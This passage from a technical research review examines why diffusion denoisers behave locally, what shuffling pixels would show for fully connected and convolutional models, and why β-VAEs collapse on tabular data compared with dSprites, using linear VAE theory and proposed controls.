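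| CIFAR10 | U-Net with self-attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kamb and Ganguli report 0.90 for the ResNet on both CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, but the agreement is high either way. High agreement is most informative on CIFAR10, because the ideal denoiser does badly there. FashionMNIST images are so similar that even copying training images gives 0.80 for the U-Net.

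Agreement drops from 0.90 to 0.77 for the U-Net with self-attention, in which any position can use information from any other. Attention often seems to turn the theory's mosaic into a coherent object, for instance by separating an animal from its background. But it may not explain the whole drop, because another developer had trained this network, and Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet.

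The CelebA results suggest that architecture is only part of the explanation. On CelebA's faces, the U-Net fits the version of the theory that includes pixel position, but on the other three datasets it fits the version without it at least as well. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net uses position on CelebA because eyes and mouths are in much the same places in every picture. The architecture is the same in all four cases, so the difference must come from the data.

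### Locality from the statistics of the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (September 2025) that the data are the main cause of locality. They point out that transformers also generate new images, although nothing in their structure makes them local, and that a U-Net can usually use the whole image, so if these models behave locally, they must have learned to.

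Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that compute each output as a weighted sum of the inputs. The filter rewrites the noisy image as a combination of the data's principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together. It then multiplies each component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of that component in the data and σ² is the variance of the noise, and converts the result back to pixels. Components that vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and those that vary much less shrink to nearly zero.

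Two pixels are enough to show how locality arises. Suppose each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Their components are the sum and the difference, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The filter estimates each clean pixel from both noisy ones, with these weights:

| Correlation ρ | Noise variance σ² | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
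| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A correlated pixel is almost as useful as the pixel itself when the noise is strong, but adds little when the noise is weak. In photographs, the most strongly correlated pixels are usually the closest, so the filter uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli measured this pattern in trained networks but could not derive it. The calculation doesn't require the two inputs to be adjacent, or even to be pixels, so two monthly bills with a correlation of 0.9 would get the same weights.

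Lukoianov and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much each output pixel of a trained model changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the patterns were not local. An output pixel near one eye was sensitive to input pixels around the other eye, and the pattern's shape varied with the output pixel's position.

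They also changed the data directly by adding the letter W to every CIFAR10 image, in a random colour but always in the same place, and then training a new U-Net. All the pixels on the letter now varied together, however far apart they were. At low noise levels, the model's sensitivity took the shape of a W, where it would normally have been confined to a few adjacent pixels. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the experiment changed the correlations in the data while keeping the architecture the same.

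Finally, they replaced the fitted patches in Kamb and Ganguli's theory with masks computed from the data's correlations, and compared several theories with a trained U-Net. Here r² is the coefficient of determination, so the figures are not comparable with the r² values in the previous table. It is negative when a theory's prediction is less accurate than a constant prediction.

| Prediction | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
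|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.303 | 0.795 | 0.283 |
| Patches by Niedoba and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.301 |
| Masks from the data's correlations | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| A second U-Net with a different seed | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The masks do best on all three datasets. Lukoianov and colleagues also report that the Wiener filter beats the earlier patch theories, but on CIFAR10 it does so only on mean squared error, and the patches by Niedoba and colleagues have a higher r². The last row shows how much the masks leave unexplained. On MNIST, they reach 0.491, while a second network trained in the same way reaches 0.969. Pairwise correlations therefore miss much of what these networks learn about digits, and Lukoianov and colleagues list relying on them as a limitation.

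The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An architecture limits what each output can depend on, and the data influence which inputs within that limit the model uses. A U-Net could learn the W because it can take in the whole image, whereas the ResNet, limited to 17×17 pixels, could not have learned a link between opposite edges in a single denoising step. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues describe the architecture's main role as capturing the locality already present in the data. They also combine the two accounts when they summarise earlier work by Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues. That work, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), found that denoising networks in effect project an image onto a small set of patterns adapted to its structure. On this view, the networks generalise well because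 their built-in biases happen to suit photographs. Those biases might not suit other kinds of data.

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues that neither account is sufficient. It compares diffusion models that use different denoisers but were all trained on the same 1,000 CelebA images. The generated images differed greatly between architectures, and the statistics of the data cannot explain this because every model had the same data. Some local, convolutional denoisers copied the training images while others produced heavy blur, so the size of the neighbourhood does not explain the results either. A large network can memorise 1,000 images, so the contrast might be weaker with more data.

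The evidence for large image generators is only indirect. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion Without Self-Attention* (2025) examines attention in two diffusion transformers, FLUX and PixArt, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most positions drew mainly on their immediate surroundings, although attention allowed them to draw on the whole image. We would expect this if the models learn local behavior from their training data.

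### Local filters in fully connected networks

All the models in that debate are diffusion models, most of them convolutional, but the 2026 comparison of dSprites with tables used fully connected VAEs. The closest evidence on how fully connected networks treat images comes from Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to distinguish two classes of artificial 28×28 images, one with finer texture than the other. The network was right more than 98% of the time.

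After training, about half the neurons had large weights only in one small region of the image, and in similar experiments the regions of different neurons together covered the whole input. Their weights also resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The other neurons had wave-like weights that extended across the image. To measure the difference, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio of a neuron's weights w:

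IPR = Σⱼ wⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ wⱼ²)²

A neuron with equal weights on nine pixels and none elsewhere scores 1/9, or 0.11. One with equal weights on all 784 pixels scores about 0.001.

They then replaced the images with random Gaussian ones that had exactly the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. The network was almost as accurate, but every neuron became wave-like. So in this experiment, correlation between neighbouring pixels was not enough to produce local neurons without the more complex dependencies that come with edges.

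This is compatible with the work of Lukoianov and colleagues, who derived locality from pairwise correlations alone. They measured how a whole model's output depends on its input, while Ingrosso and Goldt looked at the weights of single neurons. A model can be local as a whole without having local parts, and the Wiener filter is an example. When the data has the same statistics at every position, the filter's components are waves that cover the entire image, but their contributions cancel at a distance, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood. A researcher who finds local sensitivity in an image model therefore cannot infer that its circuits consist of local detectors.

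It is also unclear whether the fully connected dSprites models learned local filters. The sharp edges of the drawn shapes make local filters more likely, but these models were trained on 49,000 images, whereas Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million for one of their networks with 20×20 inputs. They also note that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure when trained in the ordinary way to classify real images.

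### The pixel-shuffling test

To separate the effect of pixel arrangement from that of pixel correlations, a researcher can shuffle the pixel positions at random, using the same rearrangement for every image in the dataset, and train the model again. The shuffled images look like noise, but the correlations among pixels, whether in pairs or larger groups, are unchanged.

For a fully connected network, the result follows without running the experiment. Let x be an image written as a list of pixels, P the matrix that shuffles the list, and W and b the weights and biases of the first layer. The layer computes Wx + b. If a second network receives the shuffled image Px and has the same weights with their columns shuffled in the same way, WPᵀ, it computes

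(WPᵀ)(Px) + b = Wx + b

because PᵀP undoes the shuffle. With three pixels (1, 0, 0.4) and weights (2, −1, 0.5), for example, the sum is 2.2. Reversing both lists gives (0.4, 0, 1) and (0.5, −1, 2), and the sum is still 2.2. All later layers then receive the same numbers, including the latent layer of a VAE.

Training preserves this match. The gradient for the first layer's weights is δxᵀ, where δ depends only on what happens in later layers. For the second network it is δ(Px)ᵀ = (δxᵀ)Pᵀ, the same gradient with its columns shuffled. Each update therefore changes corresponding weights by the same amount, including with common variants of gradient descent that adjust each weight separately. In a VAE's decoder, the second network instead has the rows of its last layer's weights shuffled, which shuffles its reconstruction. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so their order does not affect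 it.

The only remaining condition for the second network to match the first exactly is that it starts from the shuffled weights W₀Pᵀ. When all the weights in a layer are drawn independently from the same distribution, as in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, W₀Pᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as W₀. Over many seeds, the two datasets therefore produce the same range of trained networks, apart from the order of the pixels. The two starting points would not be equally likely if the starting weights favoured nearby pixels.

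The measures used in the 2026 study do not depend on pixel order either. CES is an average over outputs, and specificity depends on how the effect is divided among outputs, wherever they are. Modularity and FGD stay the same as long as each pixel keeps its feature group. In dSprites it always does, because a pixel's group depends only on how the pixel varies. Assuming the study used ordinary starting weights, shuffling the dSprites pixels would not change the results beyond the usual variation between seeds. A larger change would mean that some step in the code depends on pixel order, so a shuffled run is also a useful check for errors.

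Adjacency therefore cannot directly explain any difference between dSprites and tables in that study, because a fully connected VAE processes dSprites as a table with 4,096 columns in arbitrary order. Adjacency can still have an effect through the correlations it leaves in the data. Shapes are solid, so a pixel usually has the same colour as the one beside it, and many columns nearly repeat others. Shuffling the columns preserves this redundancy, and few tables have as much of it, so it remains a possible explanation.

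The inverse participation ratio does not depend on pixel order either. If the pixels were shuffled, a neuron that had responded to one small region would respond to the same pixels scattered over the image, and its score would not change. Although an interest in local filters motivated the measure, it shows only whether a neuron relies on few inputs. It therefore also works for tables, but comparisons with images have to account for its minimum, which is one divided by the number of inputs.

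### Shuffling pixels in other architectures

The outcome for a convolutional model is not known in advance, because its filters combine adjacent pixels, which are mostly unrelated after shuffling. Training convolutional VAEs like the 2025 study's on shuffled dSprites images would show which of that study's findings depend on adjacent pixels being related. If the β-VAE still had better disentanglement and weaker causal effects than the standard VAE, that finding would not depend on related neighbours and would be more likely to hold for tabular data.

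If the difference disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the shuffled models would probably reconstruct their images less well, and poor reconstruction is itself associated with low CES. The researcher would need to compare models with similar reconstruction errors, for example by giving the shuffled ones more training or more filters. Fully connected models trained on the same images provide another control. If the finding also holds in them, it does not require convolution.

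Shuffling also leaves open whether the correlations themselves produce a finding. Other changes to the images can test that:

| Change to the dataset | Related pixels are adjacent | Pairwise correlations | More complex dependencies, such as edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed shuffle of all pixels | No | Kept | Kept |
| Random Gaussian images with the same correlations | Yes | Kept | Removed |
| Each pixel's values reassigned at random among the images | No | Removed | Removed |

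Only the fixed shuffle keeps the generative factors, since a shuffled picture of a large ellipse still has a known shape, size and position. With the other two changes, a researcher can measure CES or specificity but not DCI, which requires known factors.

Shuffling blocks of pixels can show the scale at which spatial arrangement matters to a finding. A 64×64 image, for example, can be divided into 64 blocks of 8×8 pixels. Rearranging the blocks keeps the arrangement of pixels within each one but destroys larger structure, and rearranging the pixels within each block does the opposite. If a finding holds after the first change but not the second, it depends on fine detail such as edges.

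Transformers fall between the two cases. Kamb and Ganguli note that a diffusion transformer distinguishes positions only through its positional embeddings, which are numbers added to mark where each image patch belongs. If the model learns these embeddings from random starting values, rearranging whole patches makes no difference, by the same argument as for fully connected networks. Moving pixels between patches changes the result, because the model then receives different pixels together. Fixed embeddings that encode distance would also make the order of the patches matter.

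### Neighbours in other kinds of data

A finding that depends on locality may still hold for other data if those data have a suitable notion of neighbours. The table compares the main cases.

| Data | Neighbours | Does a shifted pattern keep its meaning? | Important distant links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | In two directions | Mostly | Some, such as matching limbs |
| Centred faces | In two directions | No | Many, such as the two eyes |
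| Sound | In time | Mostly | Repetition, rhythm |
| Time series | In time | Depends on the calendar | Daily and yearly cycles |
| Text | In word order | Often | Grammar and reference |
| Proteins | Along the chain | Sometimes | Contacts in the folded shape |
| Most tables | None | No | Not defined, as there is no distance |

Sound and time series are the closest to images. Ingrosso and Goldt repeated their experiment with one-dimensional inputs of 100 values, in which correlation decreased with distance. They again found neurons that each responded to a short stretch and together covered the whole input. However, these inputs were artificial, and in real signals correlation often rises again at a distance. In a recording with 16,000 values per second, a steady tone of 200 cycles per second repeats every 80 values, so each value is more closely related to the one 80 steps earlier than to the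 one 20 steps earlier. Lukoianov and colleagues' reasoning implies that a denoiser trained on such tones should be sensitive to several separate stretches of the input. Hourly electricity demand would similarly be correlated with demand at the same hour on the previous day. Its patterns also depend on the time of day, much as features in a portrait depend on position, so a model that ignored position would miss part of the structure.

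Words have neighbours, as pixels do, but they often depend on words further away. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the closer "cabinet". A text model restricted to short stretches would produce plausible phrases that don't fit together, much as an image model can draw trousers with three legs. A word can't change slightly the way a pixel can, so the denoising theory could apply only to text models that add noise to the lists of numbers representing the words.

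Adjacent amino acids in a protein affect each other, but two that are 100 positions apart in the chain can also touch once the protein folds. A change to one may then require a change to the other. These contacts resemble the link between the two eyes in CelebA-HQ, but the eyes are in the same place in every picture, whereas the contacts differ between protein families. The Wiener filter uses one fixed pattern of sensitivity for all inputs, so it would describe a model of a single protein family better than a model of all proteins.

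Tables generally have no distance between columns and no meaningful shifts. Kamb and Ganguli's result on equivariance also applies to symmetries other than shifts. The best denoiser that obeys a given symmetry is the ideal denoiser for the dataset enlarged with every transformed copy of its examples. This is harmless for molecules, where the copies are the same molecules rotated, but it causes problems when the data lack the symmetry. Shifting the columns of a census table, for example, would add records in which a person's age appears in the column for weekly working hours.

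A column in a table can depend on a few others, and a model may learn to use only those. This is locality in the broader sense used by Lukoianov and colleagues, whose masks can include any set of inputs, adjacent or not. For example, exactly one of the indicator columns for a census question equals 1, so each indicator depends on the others. For ordered columns, such as the monthly bills in Credit Default, a researcher could use a one-dimensional convolution and repeat the run with the months shuffled. If the results changed, the model would depend on the order of the months, as a convolutional image model depends on the order of pixels.

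## Checking whether the finding depends on uniform and redundant inputs

A picture's pixels remain homogeneous and redundant after shuffling. They all have the same type, unit and range, and a model can predict most of them from a few others. Either property could explain why the β-VAE collapsed on tables, the most dramatic result in the 2026 comparison.

| Dataset | CES, standard VAE | CES, β-VAE | Ratio | Error, standard VAE | Error, β-VAE |
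|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.22 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine Quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| Credit Default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.79 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On Adult Income, moving a latent dimension of the β-VAE has almost no effect on the output. The β-VAE's causal effect is about half the standard VAE's on Credit Default and about four fifths on dSprites. The order of Bank Marketing and Wine Quality is uncertain because the β-VAE's error varied a lot between seeds on both (standard deviations of 0.141 and 0.115).

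Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mixture of column types and claim that it is worse in more mixed tables. They also point out that neighbouring pixels repeat much of each other's information, so a penalty that leaves enough capacity for a picture may be too strict for a table.

The Wine Quality result is evidence against the explanation based on column types. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* (2009) page lists all 11 inputs as real numbers, yet the β-VAE lost two thirds of its CES on this dataset. It lost less on Credit Default, which mixes payment-status codes with sums of money.

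### When a linear VAE drops a direction

The redundancy explanation can be made exact for a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder compute only weighted sums. What such a model learns depends on the data's principal components, the patterns of inputs that vary together. Let λ be the variance of the data along one component. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, worked out the best solution for each component. For the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL, their result is as follows:

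- If λ is at most β/2, the model drops the component. The KL term is 0 and the component adds λ to the error.
- If λ is greater than β/2, the model keeps the component, provided it has a latent dimension to spare. It encodes the component with noise σ² = β/(2λ), which leaves an error of β/2 and a KL term of ½ ln(2λ/β).

(Wang and Ziyin divide the squared error by 2η², where η² is the noise variance that the decoder assumes. Leaving the error undivided amounts to setting η² to 1/2.)

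Keeping a component therefore adds (β/2)(1 + ln(2λ/β)) to the loss, and dropping it adds λ. Let u = 2λ/β. Because 1 + ln u < u when u > 1, keeping the component adds less than dropping it whenever λ exceeds β/2.

For m inputs with variance 1 that all have the same positive correlation ρ with each other, the largest component has

λ = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a generative factor moves 400 standardised pixels with a correlation of 0.5. Then λ is 200.5, far above the threshold of 2 at β = 4, so the model keeps the component. The loss is 11.2 with the component and would be 200.5 without it. Now suppose a factor moves four standardised columns of a table with a correlation of 0.3. Then λ is 1.9, so the model drops the component at β = 4. At β = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the model keeps the component with a loss of 1.17.

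At β = 4, a linear VAE cannot keep a single standardised column on its own, for which λ is 1, or even two identical columns, for which λ is exactly 2. It can keep only variation that at least three columns share. A standard VAE, with β = 1, can keep single columns if it has enough latent dimensions.

This changes part of Roy and colleagues' account, which says that the KL penalty suppresses all latent dimensions equally. In the linear case, every component that the model keeps does have the same error, β/2. But at β = 4 that error is only 1% of the pixel factor's variance, whereas it would be all the variance of a component with λ = 2, so the same β barely affects the pixel factor but would eliminate the other component.

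They also ask whether the β-VAE would degrade gradually or abruptly as β increases. In Wang and Ziyin's solution, the decoder's weight for a component is √(λ − β/2), which shrinks steadily to 0 and then stays there. Components disappear one by one, from weakest to strongest, and collapse is complete when the last one disappears. Wang and Ziyin add that partial collapse can help by removing weak components that may be noise.

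Components and latent dimensions don't always correspond one to one. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) shows that if every latent dimension has the same fixed noise, the model can spread the surviving components over all its dimensions, so that none looks dead. In ordinary training, the model learns the noise for each dimension. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, report that some dimensions then typically become precise while others fill with noise.

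### Collapse in nonlinear VAEs

Real VAEs are not linear, so the threshold needs testing. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on handwritten digits (MNIST) and faces (CelebA) with the decoder's noise variance fixed at different values. Doubling this variance has the same effect on the best solution as doubling β. They counted a latent dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the training images.

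| Fixed noise variance | Equivalent β | Collapsed, MNIST (200 dimensions) | Collapsed, CelebA (500 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 89.9% | 80.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 27.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST results match the linear theory's prediction that more dimensions collapse as β increases. On CelebA, the share of collapsed dimensions rises from 2.5% to 32.7% when the variance falls from 1 to 0.1, which the linear theory cannot explain. The β values apply only to these experiments, because Lucas and colleagues transformed the pixel values before training.

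Wang and Ziyin predicted the thresholds more precisely. They trained nonlinear VAEs with five latent dimensions on MNIST, whose five largest components have values of 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. As they raised β past each value, the generated digits became more blurred and less varied, and the model collapsed completely at about β = 5 in their units. (The paper labels these values as square roots of variances, but collapse near 5 fits only if they are the variances themselves.)

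In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a fully collapsed model is stable, meaning that every small change to it increases the loss. They found the same threshold, applied to the largest component, without assuming a linear network. In experiments on artificial data, small photographs and pictures of clothing, the KL term reached 0 at about the predicted point. The clothing experiment used a convolutional β-VAE, so the threshold does not seem to depend on fully connected layers.

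A solution can be stable without being the best one. Wang and Ziyin prove that the two properties coincide for linear VAEs, so a stable collapsed model is also the best model. A nonlinear VAE may have a better solution that training does not find.

### Summed or averaged error

The threshold depends on how the code computes the loss. Many programs average the squared error over the inputs instead of summing it, and some also average the KL term over the latent dimensions. With n inputs and ten latent dimensions, the three versions give these thresholds:

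| Squared error | KL term | λ must exceed | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | β/2 | 2 |
| Averaged over inputs | Summed | βn/2 | 2n |
| Averaged over inputs | Averaged over latent dimensions | βn/20 | n/5 |

Roy and colleagues do not give the formula for their loss, but their results help narrow down what it could be. The component variances of n standardised inputs add up to n, so no component's variance can exceed 2n. If they had averaged only the error, a linear β-VAE would have collapsed completely on all five datasets, but only the one trained on Adult Income did.

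The version with two averages is harder to exclude, because a component could hold more than a fifth of the variance. However, a trained model should have a lower loss than one that transmits nothing. If the dSprites pixels were standardised, a model that transmits nothing has an average error of 1, so the β-VAE's error of 0.260 is an improvement of 0.74. With two averages, each unit of KL would add 0.4 to the loss, so the KL could be at most 1.85. That is enough information to distinguish about six equally common groups of pictures (e^1.85 ≈ 6.4), which is far too few to reproduce three quarters of the variance when a small shape can appear almost anywhere.

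The error was therefore most likely summed. This argument fails if the pixels kept their original values of 0 and 1, but then the published errors suggest that the dSprites models had not learned their data at all.

### Why the number of inputs is a poor guide

Higgins and colleagues, who introduced the β-VAE, suggested a simple correction for comparing models of different sizes. They multiply β by the number of latent dimensions and divide it by the number of inputs. With β = 4 and ten latent dimensions, the rescaled values are:

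| Dataset | Rescaled β | β-VAE's CES relative to the standard VAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Adult Income | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Credit Default | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Wine Quality | 3.6 | 0.32 |

The rescaled β is much lower for dSprites than for any table, which fits the mild effect on dSprites. But among the tables, ranking by rescaled β almost reverses the ranking by severity of collapse. Adult Income has the lowest rescaled β and the worst collapse.

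In the linear theory, the number of latent dimensions limits how many components the model can keep but does not affect the threshold. Adding inputs matters only if they vary together with other inputs. For example, forty more pixels inside the same shape increase λ, but forty unrelated columns do not change it.

Li and colleagues' photographs illustrate the difference. They reduced the pictures to 8×8 greyscale pixels and standardised each pixel, leaving 64 inputs, fewer than Adult Income has. With ten latent dimensions and β = 4, the rescaled β would be about 0.6, between the values for Adult Income and Bank Marketing. But the largest component has a variance of 23.78, or 37% of the total, so with a summed error a VAE would collapse completely only once β reached about 48. If the pixels had been uncorrelated, every component would have had a variance of 1 and the VAE would have collapsed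 completely at β = 2.

### Correlated columns and the remaining differences

Credit Default has the mildest collapse of the four tables, and its monthly bills make it the most obviously redundant. If every pair of the six monthly bills had a correlation of 0.9, their shared component would have λ = 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, well above the threshold of 2. The three other groups of columns could each add a component, since for example payment status also tends to persist from month to month.

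Wine Quality has no such series, but its columns are not independent. The full table has 6,497 rows, according to OpenML, a public collection of datasets. The 2026 study trained on 4,547 rows, which is 70% of these, so Roy and colleagues must have combined red and white wines. Any chemical differences between the two would make several columns vary together, and a component that separates red from white could be among the few that remain at β = 4. Colouring a plot of the latent values by wine type would be one way to check this.

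Roy and colleagues do not report how strongly the columns are correlated, but their reconstruction errors allow a partial test. In the linear case, the error of each component is λ or β/2, whichever is smaller. Raising β from 1 to 4 therefore adds at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the summed error for each latent dimension, or 15 for ten dimensions. (If the researchers decoded the latent means instead of noisy values, the limit is about 19.) Multiplying the published differences in average error by the number of inputs gives the actual increases:

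| Dataset | Rise in average error | Number of inputs | Rise in summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 0.506 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Credit Default | 0.277 | 23 | 6.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.494 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Adult Income | 0.474 | about 100 | about 47 |
| dSprites | 0.014 | 4,096 | 57 |

Wine Quality and Credit Default are within the limit. The increase for dSprites is above it, but one standard deviation between seeds corresponds to about 40 units, so the excess may be due to chance. The β-VAE's loss in squared error was greater per picture on dSprites than per row on any table, but it is barely visible because it is spread over 4,096 pixels.

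Bank Marketing and Adult Income exceed the limit by more than variation between seeds can easily explain. These two tables have the most inputs, many of them indicator columns. Redundancy can account for the contrast between dSprites and tables in general, and for the results on the two smaller tables, but something about the indicator columns probably also matters for Bank Marketing and Adult Income.

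### Mixed columns under one squared error

A fully connected VAE trained with squared error receives no information about which columns are categorical, so a column's type can affect the model only through the scale of its values and the shape of their distribution. Scale alone makes a large difference, as these examples for a linear VAE show. Each row describes one question unrelated to the rest of the table.

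| Question | Preparation | Largest λ | Kept at β = 1? | Kept at β = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Standardised | 1 | Yes | No |
| Yes or no, evenly split | Two indicators, 0 or 1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Yes or no, evenly split | Two standardised indicators | 2 | Yes | No |
| Yes or no, 10% yes | Two indicators, 0 or 1 | 0.18 | No | No |
| Five equally common answers | Five indicators, 0 or 1 | 0.2 | No | No |
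| Five equally common answers | Five standardised indicators | 1.25 | Yes | No |
| Income in thousands, standard deviation 20 | None | 400 | Yes | Yes |

If indicators keep their values of 0 and 1, even a standard VAE does not lower its loss by storing an unrelated categorical question, although it stores an unrelated numerical one. Standardising the indicators reverses the imbalance, because a question with 40 possible answers then contributes 40 units to the total variance and age contributes only one. An unscaled column such as income can dominate training completely, because reconstructing that column accurately reduces the loss most.

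A single categorical question never passes the threshold of 2 at β = 4. For standardised indicators, this holds for any number of answers and any answer frequencies, because the largest λ within one question never exceeds 2. A linear β-VAE can therefore keep information about such questions only if several of them are related.

The shape of the distribution matters because a nonlinear model can exploit rare values. For example, an indicator that equals 1 in one row out of a hundred has a variance of 1 once standardised, so a linear VAE drops it at β = 4, which adds 1 to the loss. A nonlinear VAE could instead encode the rare rows with μ = 4.3 and σ = 0.3, and all the others as pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Its decoder would return the rare value if the latent value is above 3.5 and the common value otherwise. The KL term is about 10 for the rare rows and 0 for the rest, so with β = 4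 the penalty averages 0.40. Occasional decoding mistakes add an average error of 0.03. The total loss is 0.43, less than half the loss from dropping the column.

A collapsed model cannot reach this solution gradually, because below the threshold every small step away from collapse increases the loss, and the benefit appears only after large changes to the encoder and decoder. At β = 1, the collapsed state is unstable for any standardised column, so training leaves it and may then find ways to store rare categories. At β = 4, training may stay stuck in the collapsed state. The β-VAE would then lose everything the standard VAE had gained from its nonlinear layers, which could explain why the error on Adult Income and Bank Marketing rose by more than the linear limit.

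This explanation is a hypothesis, and Adult Income does not fit it neatly. The collapsed state is stable only if the largest component has a variance below 2. Census answers are correlated (husbands, for example, are both married and male), so standardised indicators could well produce a larger component. The published error of 0.951 is far too high for indicators left at 0 and 1, whose much smaller components would have made complete collapse unsurprising. The dataset is public, so the largest component of the standardised version could be computed to check whether the hypothesis predicts complete collapse.

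### A likelihood for each type of column

A natural remedy is to model each column according to its type and noise level. For a categorical question, the decoder can output a probability for each answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a numerical column, the decoder can learn the noise variance. All columns then contribute to the loss in the same unit, and recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars no longer changes what the model learns.

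This does not help the β-VAE at β = 4. If the model has no information about the answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question, that question adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the reconstruction loss. A latent dimension that transmits the answer removes at most 0.69 of that loss, but its KL term is at least 0.69, because the KL term is never smaller than the information transmitted. At β = 1 the reduction can at most equal the KL penalty, and at any higher β the penalty is larger. If m questions always have the same answer, transmitting it once reduces the reconstruction loss by up to m × 0.69, which can lower the total loss only if β is below m. At β = 4, more than four questions would have to share the same answer.

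Numerical columns behave similarly. In a collapsed model, the learned noise variance of a standardised column is 1, and the threshold is λ > β, compared with λ > β/2 for a summed squared error. At β = 4, a group of three identical columns would pass the threshold with a summed squared error but not with learned noise. Changing the likelihood without also changing β may therefore lead to more collapse.

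Lucas and colleagues found that learning a single noise variance for all pixels helped their digit models reach good solutions, but the starting value still mattered. Although the final variances were similar, 74% of the latent dimensions collapsed when training started from a variance of 10, compared with 23% when it started from 0.01. Wang and Ziyin prove that learning this variance cannot prevent complete collapse on every dataset unless β is below 1.

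Separate likelihoods do not fully solve the imbalance either. Better predictions of a yes-or-no answer can lower the loss by at most 0.69, but the reduction from a numerical column has no upper limit. If the model reduces the squared error of a standardised column from 1 to 0.01 and adjusts the noise variance to match, the loss falls by ½ ln 100, or 2.3. The learned variance also changes each column's influence on training, because squared error in a column with a noise variance of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as in a column with a variance of 1. Columns that are easy to predict, such as one month's bill given the previous month's, can therefore dominate the later stages of training.

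### Separating redundancy from column type

The simplest control is to compute the largest λ for each dataset before training, then sweep β and compare models at equal β/λ instead of equal β. In the worked example, the four columns would need a β of about 0.04 to match the β/λ of the 400 pixels at β = 4. If the β-VAE's CES falls by a similar proportion on images and tables at equal β/λ, the finding that a higher β weakens latent dimensions transfers, and only the scale of β differs. The largest λ describes only the strongest component, so a closer comparison would also match the next few.

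Changing the data can separate redundancy from type more directly:

| Change | Kept | Removed | Expected result at β = 4 if redundancy explains the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign each Credit Default column's values at random among the rows | Type and scale of every column | Correlations | Complete collapse |
| Replace Adult Income with random Gaussian data that has the same correlations | Correlations | Indicators and rare values | The same collapse |
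| Use only 23 widely spaced dSprites pixels | Uniform type | Most redundancy | A collapse like that on tables |

The Gaussian replacement is most informative for Adult Income. If the standard VAE's error is much higher on the Gaussian version than on the real table, its nonlinear layers were exploiting the indicators. The damage from raising β should then shrink to within the linear limit.

Copying columns would show whether the code sums or averages the squared error over the inputs. If every column of Wine Quality appears ten times, a summed error becomes ten times as large for the same reconstruction, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The β-VAE at β = 4 should then behave like one trained on the original table at β = 0.4. If the code averages the error instead, copying the columns does not change the loss.

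To find out whether the β-VAE is stuck in a collapsed state, a researcher can train it at β = 1, then raise β slowly to 4. If the model keeps latent dimensions that it never develops when trained at β = 4 from the start, the original collapse was a failure of training rather than the best solution for that table. Lucas and colleagues found that image VAEs trained with a KL weight that rises from 0 to 1 typically collapse again once the weight reaches 1. The rare-value example suggests that a table with many indicators could behave differently.

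## Checking whether the finding depends on how the benchmark images were made

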